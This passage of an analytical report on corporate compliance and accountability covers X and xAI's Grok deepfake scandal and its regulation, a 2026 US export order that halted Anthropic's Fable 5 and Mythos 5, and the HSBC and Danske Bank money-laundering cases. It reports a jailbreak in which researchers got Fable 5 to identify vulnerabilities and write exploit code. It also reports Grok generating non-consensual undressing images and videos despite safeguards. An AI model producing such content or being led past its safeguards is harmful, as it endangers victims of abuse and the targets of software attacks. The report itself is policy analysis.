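It can also work quickly when the fault is in the platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes a flaw in X's age checks that let some unverified accounts see pornography. The Dublin company changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the matter. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and fixing it required no change to xAI's model.

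The legal separation between X and xAI may also matter less inside the group than it does to regulators. Musk controlled both companies and announced the image tool himself, so he could presumably have ordered both to withdraw it. An officer in Dublin would have needed to persuade him or someone he trusted.

### A compliance function with access to the board

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a stronger kind of regional officer than most laws require. Under Article 41, each platform must set up a compliance function, with one or more officers, that is independent of the company's operations. The function must have enough authority, stature and resources to do its job, and access to the management body, usually the board of directors.

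The head of the function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and can warn it about risks or breaches of the Act. The company can't remove her without that body's prior approval. Her function must make sure the company identifies and reports its systemic risks and takes reasonable measures against them. It also supervises the yearly independent audit, advises staff and deals with regulators. The directors remain accountable for the arrangements that keep the function independent.

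Like a data protection officer, the head of compliance has no veto, but Article 41 also makes the compliance function responsible for ensuring that the company manages its risks. The head may therefore have to answer for measures that only the directors can order.

The corporate structure adds to the difficulty. If the Dublin company is the provider of X in the EU, as it is in the UK, the head has a right to address its directors, who could presumably switch Grok off on X in Europe. But Article 41 gives her no access to the people who run xAI, which is a different company.

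There is no public record of what X's compliance function did about Grok. The Digital Services Act requires X to give the name of the function's head to the Commission and the Irish regulator, but not to publish her warnings or the directors' replies. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) doesn't mention the function. It says the investigation covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them and sent the Commission a report, as the Act requires when a new feature could have a critical impact on those risks. The compliance function should have been closely involved in any such report.

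The best indirect evidence comes from X's annual risk reports. Vergnolle read all three and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item".

This looks bad for the compliance function, but it doesn't show who made the mistake. The officers may have overlooked Grok, or the directors may have overruled them. X may also have reasoned that another company's chatbot didn't belong in its assessment, in which case the corporate split kept the risk out of the reports. Vergnolle rejects that reading of the law. She argues that X should have assessed Grok either as part of its service or as a related system. Her argument seems very strong for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, though X could more plausibly exclude the separate app.

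A warning from Dublin might not have achieved much anyway. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year.

### Everywhere, or only where it is illegal

On 14 January, X announced two rules, which the German broadcaster DW quoted in full. Under the first, the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for any user. Under the second, X would block users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" through the Grok account or Grok in X, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". According to TechSpot, the UK was one of them.

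| Restriction | Where it applied | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users only, around 9 January | Everywhere, for public replies to Grok | Free editing elsewhere on X and in Grok's app |
| National blocks in January | Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Ordinary use in other countries |
| No editing real people into revealing clothing, 14 January | Everywhere, through the Grok account | Videos that the Guardian made from photographs and posted on X |
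| No generating such images of real people, 14 January | Countries where the images are illegal | The same images in other countries |
| Stricter safeguards, from 20 January by the companies' account | Everywhere, on X and grok.com | A video that a Dutch foundation made on 9 March |

One argument for the country-by-country rule is that laws on sexualised images of adults differ, so a company that applied the strictest law everywhere would let one parliament decide what people in other countries may make. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". Ofcom points out that the Online Safety Act doesn't require a platform to restrict what people see outside the UK.

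But for this kind of harm, a geoblock protects viewers in a country better than it protects victims there, because people elsewhere can still use the tool on somebody inside the country. ChatGPT's suspension in Italy had the same gap. If a man abroad used Grok to digitally undress a woman in Manchester, Ofcom could require X to block the image for British users. She would not come across it on X at home, but it could still circulate abroad.

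In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" against images of real people in revealing attire had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. If this is right, X needed the country-by-country rule for less than a week. The lawyers didn't explain the change. Perhaps a single rule was simpler when several regulators were hostile at once, or perhaps the companies decided that the feature wasn't worth defending anywhere.

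Restricting a tool worldwide is still different from repairing the model. The lawyers described measures that included filters to reject certain requests, and X also limited who could use some tools. The lawyers didn't mention retraining, so Grok could probably still make the images if a user found a request that the filters missed. People can also get around a regional block by appearing to be in another country.

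### The test in Amsterdam

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, tested the companies' account. On 9 March, within days of the lawyers' letter, it gave Grok a photograph of a real man and asked for a video of him undressing "as slowly as possible". The request was explicit and made little effort to get around the filters, but Grok made the video without checking whether the man had consented.

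The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that they shared the foundation's aims and that their terms of service banned such material. They had asked Offlimits for the exact prompts and account details to investigate and close any gap. They also argued that no company could technically guarantee 100% compliance.

This last point is reasonable, and one successful video doesn't show how often the safeguards failed. A failure rate over thousands of attempts would be more useful. Ofcom may have some evidence like this. Digital Policy Alert records that the regulator planned its own audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. But the companies had weakened their case by also claiming that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material at all, which the judge found inconsistent with the argument about guarantees. The judge also could not see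 why the January measures covered X and grok.com but apparently not Grok's standalone app.

On 26 March the court granted the bans. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they cover sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok can still produce either. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

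The first ban's terms protect only people who live in the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it works worldwide. Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so it can't exclude Dutch residents without dropping the function for everyone. Karlijn Han, a lawyer for the foundation, makes the same argument in Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*. The argument makes practical sense, but it is the winning side's reading of an interim judgment, and a company willing to lose €10 million could ignore the ban for some time.

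The court could do this partly because it had jurisdiction over all three companies. It took jurisdiction over xAI on the undressing claims because xAI's privacy policy names xAI as responsible for Dutch residents' data. It could also hear most of the other claims against the two American companies because they were closely connected to the case. A court with jurisdiction over only the Dublin company might have ordered Grok off X in the Netherlands, but it could not have restricted the app.

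### Where the proceedings stand

The safeguards probably did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on Grok's platform, although hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised people even when users told it that those people had not consented. The article appeared in October but does not date the tests.

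Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by 14 October, when it narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints. The European Commission's inquiry was still running in early December, and the Irish inquiry appears to be ongoing too.

A new European rule applies to the developer more directly. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026, providers may not place AI systems on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needs another rule when it has not enforced its existing ones. Her impatience is understandable, but the Digital Services Act case concerns X's duties as a platform, while the new ban would apply to xAI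 even if Grok were not connected to a social network.

The four questions can be answered only in part here. By the companies' own account, xAI knew of the problem by 4 January and X knew by 5 January, when Ofcom contacted it. It is not known whether anyone in Dublin had raised the problem before the launch. xAI could change the safeguards worldwide, and each platform company could presumably remove Grok from X in its own territory. The resulting restrictions ranged from single countries to the whole platform, but often did not cover Grok's app.

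The companies have answered regulators in writing and courts through lawyers. Paris prosecutors, who had added the deepfakes to an existing investigation of X, summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, for questioning at a hearing on 20 April 2026. Musk did not attend.

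## The US export order of June 2026: one government stops a model worldwide

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could each block Grok only within their own borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter that led to two of Anthropic's models being withdrawn from every country within hours, although the department had not asked for a worldwide halt in the letter.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software.

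### From a jailbreak to a worldwide halt

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

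At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

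The rule led to a worldwide halt because it concerned people's nationality rather than their location. It took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can use internet addresses to block most users in a country, but it can't tell from an address that someone in Chicago is Canadian. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a sales platform or coding tool built on Claude could also automatically pass a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model.

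With more notice, Anthropic could probably have kept some Americans connected. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter from Lutnick, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A list of organisations is much easier to vet than the hundreds of millions of people who had access to Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

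| Who | Return of Fable 5 | Access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General public, worldwide | From 1 July | Not offered |
| Approved US organisations | From 1 July | After the approval of 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Permitted again from 30 June | Permitted again from 26 June |
| Glasswing partners abroad | From 1 July | Anthropic was still discussing it with the government on 30 June |

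For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not the safer one, because the second letter didn't address Fable 5.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic trained it while working with the government, and reports that it stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic mentions no separate American version, so the classifier apparently applied to users everywhere.

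### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The letter cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is an odd basis for a rule that also covered Canadian lawyers. Mayer Brown calls a licence requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

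American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This would probably cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the model's weights. An ordinary user receives only the model's answers, never its weights. BIS advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought the government lacked this power.

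Commerce might reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to reconcile with how the department treats software. Giving a foreigner in America the version of a program that runs on a computer is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so some of the model's answers, such as a working cyberattack, might count. But that argument supports blocking dangerous answers better than keeping every foreigner off the model.

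Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the matter.

### Whether the flaw justified the order

The letter gave no details of the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's governance, the security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed a technical account of the jailbreak and concluded that the model was working as intended. The White House called the jailbreak very serious and kept its evidence classified.

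Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that report is accurate, the order looks disproportionate on the public evidence, although the classified evidence could change that.

Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but it does mean that a home government may have reasons other than safety for stopping a model.

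### Europe waits

The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June by warning that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported. It was also examining the practical consequences for European users and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commission could do little else, and the power it gained that August to remove a model from the EU market does not help it keep one available.

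In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argued against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. What happened with Fable 5 supports this view, since Americans also lost access and Europeans got it back on the same day as they did. The case of Mythos 5 is less reassuring, because American organisations got access first even though Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries.

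ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The export controls were in force for less than three weeks of those three months. The rest of the delay may have been due to Washington's say over foreign partners, Anthropic's own caution, or slow negotiations with ENISA. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so being outside the United States did not by itself prevent early access.

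The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic about Mythos on 14 July. *Anthropic's EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*, a blog post from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, is the available account. It reports that Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, which frustrated committee members who had expected someone from its policy leadership. Greenberg could presumably explain the safeguards well, but the committee also wanted to know about Europe's dependence on decisions made in Washington, and he could not speak for Lutnick.

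### A voluntary framework, or a licence in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models".
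3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

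Before the framework existed, OpenAI went through an improvised version of it. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman told staff officials would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, said the company accepted the limits as a short-term step but didn't want them to become the long-term default. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light", and the company announced a public launch for 9 July.

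A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decided the timing and scope of releases. The text of the executive order supports the official's account. OpenAI described its cooperation as the best route to a wide release. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on a statute.

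The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also concluded that companies now need the government's permission. The sequence of events supports both views. Officials say Anthropic turned down an informal request and then had to withdraw its models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to an informal request.

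The best evidence for this reading came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, at a House committee hearing in July. Asked whether the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). The disclaimer in the executive order is also narrower than the White House official implied. It says that section doesn't authorize a licensing system, but it leaves in place the government's powers under other laws, including the one Commerce had used against Anthropic.

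"Licensing in practice" therefore seems the better description of what happened that summer, at least for models with strong cyber abilities. But Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate without knowing what the test was, how long a decision should take or how to appeal, all of which a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually find out.

### Who owned the halt

Amazon, Anthropic and the government all knew about the jailbreak before the halt. Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 itself but, according to the government, declined to. The Commerce Department then forced a halt for every user of both models, though it did not cover Anthropic's older models or the training of new ones.

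No published account describes staff outside the United States taking part in these decisions. The order also made their jobs harder. For example, an Irish compliance officer in Dublin could not lawfully have used Fable 5 while the European Commission was studying the effects of losing it. Rozenshtein pointed out that a nationality rule might even shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

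It was at least clearer who was responsible for the halt than it is for most company decisions. The letter had Lutnick's name and a date on it, and the halt worked, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed who ordered its training pauses. That clarity was partly accidental. Is-informed letters are confidential, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

It is much less clear who judged the danger. Kessler told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, which his superior had signed, and that no such review was needed. He attributed the letter to "our evaluation of the risks", but when members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said the work belonged to CAISI, another part of the department. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

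The committee was still a forum in Bovens's sense. BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so its answers could have consequences. Members of both parties questioned its approach, and the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies.

However, the government had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Commerce can attribute that part of the halt to Anthropic, and Anthropic can reply that the order left it no workable alternative. To an outsider, both would have a point, as is usually the case with the problem of many hands.

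### How much the home government's authority explains

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it thought the order was wrong, and no European office or regulator could reverse it. The headquarters and the executives who could switch the models off were all subject to American law. This might suggest that the home government has more authority than any regional office.

But the letter's wording also contributed to the worldwide effect. If it had barred access from particular countries, Anthropic could probably have withheld the models there and kept them running elsewhere. If the European Commission had instead barred EU citizens from using Fable 5 anywhere in the world, Anthropic would have had the same trouble identifying them, but it might have blocked Europe, ignored the rest of the order and argued about jurisdiction later. It could hardly have treated the Commerce Department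 that way. Authority over a company's headquarters therefore matters a good deal, even if it doesn't explain the whole effect.

Comparing a regional compliance officer with a government is also unfair, because an officer in San Francisco could not have overruled Lutnick either. The episode is therefore weak evidence that moving an officer from Dublin to headquarters would give her more power over a release.

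The evidence comes from one order to one company. The order was in force for 18 days, and its main technical justification is still secret. Anthropic was an unusual target because of its quarrel with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI's cooperation suggests that the threat also worked on other companies, but OpenAI gave up only a few weeks of sales. No one knows what would happen if a company fought such an order in court for a year.

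## HSBC, Danske Bank and research on multinational companies

International banks have had regional compliance offices for decades, while AI companies have had them for only a few years. After serious failures at two of those banks, investigators published detailed accounts of who in the company knew what. The American subsidiary of HSBC, which is run from London, failed to monitor billions of dollars arriving from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary, including money from drug traffickers. At Danske Bank, which is run from Copenhagen, foreign customers moved about €200 billion through a small Estonian branch.

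People at both banks' headquarters had warnings that they could have acted on with the powers they already had. The cases are therefore weaker arguments for stronger central control than they appear, although HSBC responded by centralising its compliance staff.

### HSBC: a head of compliance who could only advise

HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, was a group of affiliated banks, each with its own managers and compliance staff. A US Senate subcommittee examined the group in a 2012 report, *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*. David Bagley, the head of compliance for the whole group, testified that his mandate was limited to advising, recommending and reporting. Compliance officers in each affiliate answered mainly to local managers, who had the final say, so Bagley could do little more than object.

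Group staff in London knew a good deal about HSBC Mexico, which the group had bought in 2002. In early 2008, according to the subcommittee, the Mexican bank's departing head of anti-money-laundering told a group compliance official about allegations that 60% to 70% of the money laundered in Mexico went through the bank. The percentages may have been exaggerated, but such a warning from the person who ran the controls should have alarmed the staff in London.

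HSBC's American affiliate rated Mexico in its lowest risk category until 2009. It failed to adequately monitor more than $9.4 billion from HSBC Mexico, according to CBS News' *Feds outline HSBC ties to laundering, drug money*.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012) explains why nobody warned HSBC's American bank. HSBC's affiliates had no formal way to inform one another. They reported problems to the head office in London, which decided what to tell the other affiliates. Senior executives in London knew that the Mexican problems involved US dollars, but they did not explain this to their American counterparts. HSBC accepted the prosecutors' account as true in its agreement with the department.

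Bagley's weak mandate doesn't explain this part of the failure. He needed authority to close accounts in Mexico, but anyone in London could have emailed the New York office. Perhaps each executive saw the problems in Mexico as a local matter, or assumed that colleagues at the American bank already knew.

HSBC's group compliance office tried to set rules for sanctions-related payments, according to the bank's settlement with OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. In December 2004, the group compliance office and the European and American affiliates agreed that payments would pass through the American bank with all their details visible, and that the European affiliate would stop altering payment instructions. They did not carry out the plan. In July 2005, the group compliance office banned all affiliates from making dollar payments that broke American sanctions, the first such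 rule for the whole group. But it still allowed a type of payment that could hide the real customers from the American bank, and violations continued.

### What the settlement changed

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to forfeit $1.256 billion and entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charges at the end if the company keeps its promises. HSBC (2012) announced the agreement on 11 December. In the announcement, reproduced by Mondo Visione (2012), the bank gave its group compliance office direct oversight of all its compliance officers worldwide. In *DPA for HSBC Elevates the Compliance Officer Position*, SCCE, a professional body for compliance officers, welcomed another change, which made the head of group compliance one of the bank's top 50 executives.

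Suppose a compliance officer at HSBC in Mexico City wanted to drop a customer who deposited suitcases of cash. Before the change, she reported to a local manager who might have valued that customer's business. Afterwards she reported to the compliance office in London, whose results didn't depend on that customer. She still worked in Mexico City, where she could do her job in Spanish and use what she knew about Mexican companies.

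HSBC's reform gave the head of group compliance authority over every compliance officer, including the power to make them report suspicious customers. HSBC's description of the reform does not specify whether the head of compliance could also order a customer's account closed over a business manager's objection.

The consequences for individuals were unusually broad. According to the US Department of Justice, HSBC replaced almost all of its senior management and took back bonuses from its most senior compliance and anti-money-laundering officers. It also agreed to defer part of its top executives' bonuses while the agreement lasted. Taking money from compliance officers who may only have been able to advise seems harsh, but they could have advised the American bank and apparently didn't.

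Britain's Financial Services Authority (the FSA) required HSBC to employ an independent monitor who would report to a board committee and to regulators. This gave regulators a source of information that didn't depend on the new reporting line.

Some of HSBC's compliance problems continued under central control. In 2021 the FSA's successor fined HSBC's British bank £63.9 million for weak automated monitoring of transactions between 2010 and 2018. Most of that period came after the reform, and the bank was in the group's home country.

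### Danske Bank: comfort from Estonia

Danske bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007, which owned an Estonian bank with many customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries. Danske turned the Estonian bank into a branch the next year. The fullest account of what followed is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which Danske commissioned from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle.

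The branch served about 10,000 of these foreign customers between 2007 and 2015. They received and sent on about €200 billion, an average of €20 million each. The whole sum can't be called laundered money, because a bank can rarely prove that a payment came from a crime. By September 2018 the investigators had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those that looked riskiest, and considered the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious too, but gave no estimate.

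Danske planned to move its Baltic banks onto the group's computer platform but dropped the plan in August 2008 because it would cost too much. The Estonian branch therefore stayed outside the group's systems for monitoring customers and transactions. Its staff did most of their screening by hand, and many of their documents were in Estonian or Russian. Even a diligent compliance officer in Copenhagen would have struggled to see what the branch was doing.

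The branch's high profits were easier to see. In May 2011 a presentation to Danske's board showed that the branch's return on equity, before loan losses, had risen from 45% in 2007 to 58% in 2010. The presentation did not mention the foreign customers who helped produce those returns.

Headquarters also received warnings it could read without a special computer system. In June 2007 Russia's central bank wrote that the Estonian bank's customers were taking part in dubious transactions worth billions of roubles a month, and the Danish financial regulator passed the letter to Danske. On 16 August the Estonian regulator issued a critical inspection report, in Estonian. Eleven days later, Danske's legal and compliance departments told the Danish regulator that the inspection had produced no material observations. Bruun & Hjejle thought it would have been more correct to say that it had. An English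 summary reached Danske's group compliance office only on 20 September.

The Danish regulator, the Danish FSA, also spoke to Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor. Both said that the Estonian bank had no problems with money-laundering risks, and the Danish FSA passed this on to the Estonian regulator, which had just found the opposite. The chief auditor's department was relying on local auditors in Estonia, so reassurance from Estonia had travelled through Copenhagen and the Danish FSA back to Estonia.

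Something similar happened in 2013, when the branch drafted minutes of a meeting with the Estonian regulator. The minutes recorded that the branch's rules against money laundering met the requirements. The regulator added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average. Danske sent the minutes to the Danish regulator, and Danske's group compliance office told the board that the Estonian regulator had confirmed that the branch's procedures were appropriate. According to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia*, the Estonian regulator reported its findings to Denmark in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014.

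Group compliance staff visited the branch in May 2012 and learned that it was not screening incoming payments. This was a serious gap because the branch's business consisted largely of payments from abroad. They still rated two areas of the branch yellow and the rest green in their risk overview for the year. That November, the group's internal auditors gave the branch's anti-money-laundering work their highest rating and recommended no improvements.

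### The whistleblower and the slow exit

On 27 December 2013 an employee at the branch emailed a member of Danske's executive board and staff in three other departments. The subject line included the words "knowingly dealing with criminals". The employee reported that one customer had filed false accounts with the British companies register, and that somebody at the branch had helped the customer replace them with other false accounts.

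This time Danske sent auditors from outside the branch, who spent four days there in February 2014. An employee told three of them that the branch did not identify the people behind some customers because doing so could get the customers into trouble if the Russian authorities asked. The auditors also found that the branch had lucrative agreements with Russian intermediaries whose own clients it didn't know. Thomas Borgen, Danske's chief executive, replied that his colleagues should consider stopping new business immediately and closing the rest in a controlled way.

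The closure took almost two years. A working group heard within days that the branch had shut down its business with intermediaries, but some intermediaries kept making payments. The branch reviewed its own customers, and in the first half of 2015 it still planned to keep most of them. It began a proper exit only after the last bank handling its dollar payments pulled out and the Estonian regulator intervened. Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that Danske had reported the whistleblower's findings to any regulator in 2014.

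By February 2014 headquarters knew about the problem and had the authority to close the accounts, so the computer system and the language barrier can't excuse this delay. Headquarters apparently came to think the problem was under control and the critics were mostly describing the past.

Outside banks had more effect than most of Danske's own staff. One bank that cleared dollar payments for the branch ended the relationship in 2013 because of money-laundering concerns. This alerted headquarters but didn't stop the payments, because another bank seems to have agreed to clear them.

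### Who answered

Bruun & Hjejle placed the main responsibility on the branch's business staff. They also found that employees at headquarters had breached their duties, and they criticised the group's legal, compliance and audit departments. Danske used the three lines of defence model, and all three lines had failed at both branch and group level. The bank reported eight former employees to the Estonian police. The investigators could not publish an assessment of any individual without that person's consent, so the public knows little about what anyone else did.

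The assessments of the board, its chairman and Borgen did become public, at their request. Bruun & Hjejle concluded that none of them had breached their legal duties to the bank. Borgen had been the executive responsible for the Baltic business from 2009 to 2012, but the investigators found that nobody had shown him clear warning signs in that period. They thought that as chief executive he could have done more to ensure that staff debated and recorded problems thoroughly. He still resigned, and Compliance Matters' *Danske Bank's CEO resigns as bank publishes report on Estonian portfolio* quotes a statement in which he accepted management responsibility for what happened in the bank.

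The legal reasoning behind these findings is defensible. The board heard about problems in 2014 along with assurances that managers were dealing with them, and the law generally lets directors rely on what their staff report. The uncomfortable consequence is that directors have a stronger defence when the reporting they receive is worse. The Danish regulator gave a good answer to this in May 2018, when it wrote that management must pay more attention once it hears worrying things about its controls.

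Bruun & Hjejle also advised Danske on other matters, and openly declined to call its investigation impartial. Its findings clearing the bank's leaders therefore call for some caution, though the report also contains much that embarrassed them. Danske accepted that there were failings at both the branch and headquarters, and that it had reacted too late and too slowly. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

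| Question | HSBC | Danske Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the problem? | Staff in Mexico and London. London did not warn the American bank | Branch staff. Headquarters had warnings from 2007 and accepted them in early 2014 |
| Who could stop it? | Local managers. The head of group compliance could only advise | Branch managers and the executives in Copenhagen |
| How far did the stop reach? | The settlement brought new controls to the whole group | One group of customers at one branch, gone by early 2016 |
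| Who answered afterwards? | HSBC as a company, most of its senior management, and compliance officers who lost bonuses | Danske as a company, a chief executive who resigned after the investigators cleared him, and eight former employees reported to police |

### Integration and responsiveness

Management scholars had described the trade-off behind these cases long before either scandal. In *The Multinational Mission* (1987), Prahalad and Doz argued that international companies face pressure for both global integration and local responsiveness. Global integration means common systems and central decisions, which save money and keep the parts of the company consistent. Local responsiveness is needed because customers, laws and governments differ between countries. Both pressures can be strong at once, and different activities within a company may need different treatment.

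Bartlett and Ghoshal took this further in *Managing Across Borders* (1989), a study of nine large companies. They recommended what they called a transnational organisation, in which different national units lead on different matters and share what they know with each other and with headquarters.

For compliance, this suggests dividing the work by task. Danske could have put its transaction monitoring on one system and left Russian-speaking staff in Tallinn to judge what the documents meant. HSBC lacked the links between national units that Bartlett and Ghoshal thought important. But Bartlett and Ghoshal were writing about products and strategy, and their scheme is more useful for classifying companies than for predicting which will break the law.

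In *When the Boss Comes to Town* (2020), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos tested whether misconduct falls when managers can visit a site more easily. They couldn't observe visits directly, so they used flight times, as they explain in Strategic Finance's *Corporate misconduct and manager visits*. When a new route cut the journey from headquarters to a facility by at least two hours each way, they compared the facility's recorded violations before and after the change.

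For example, a direct flight from Philadelphia to Portland, Oregon, began in 2006 and saved travellers a stop in Denver. A company based in Philadelphia could now reach its Portland site more easily. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos compared that site with the company's other sites, in case the whole company had changed, and with the Portland sites of companies based in other cities, in case something had changed in Portland.

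The full sample covered 423,599 American facilities from 2000 to 2017, of which 10,556, about 2.5%, had a recorded violation. There were 21,268 violations at 1,165 companies, and almost three-quarters concerned workplace health and safety. After flights became shorter, penalties fell by 23.4%.

The design is clever and the effect is large, but the study has limits that matter here. All the flights were within the United States, so the result doesn't cover differences in law or language. The data include only misconduct that regulators penalized. The researchers also measured how easy visits were and inferred that executives made more of them. Shorter flights make it just as much easier for site managers to travel to headquarters, and those trips could have produced the same result.

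The Danske case is a reason not to read the study as proof that visits work. The Estonian branch had a compliance visit in 2012 and a visit from the bank's chairman in August 2014. The branch's presentation to the chairman described the foreign customers as highly profitable and did not mention money laundering. The visit that worked was in February 2014, when auditors from outside the branch came to check specific allegations.

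### The case for local compliance

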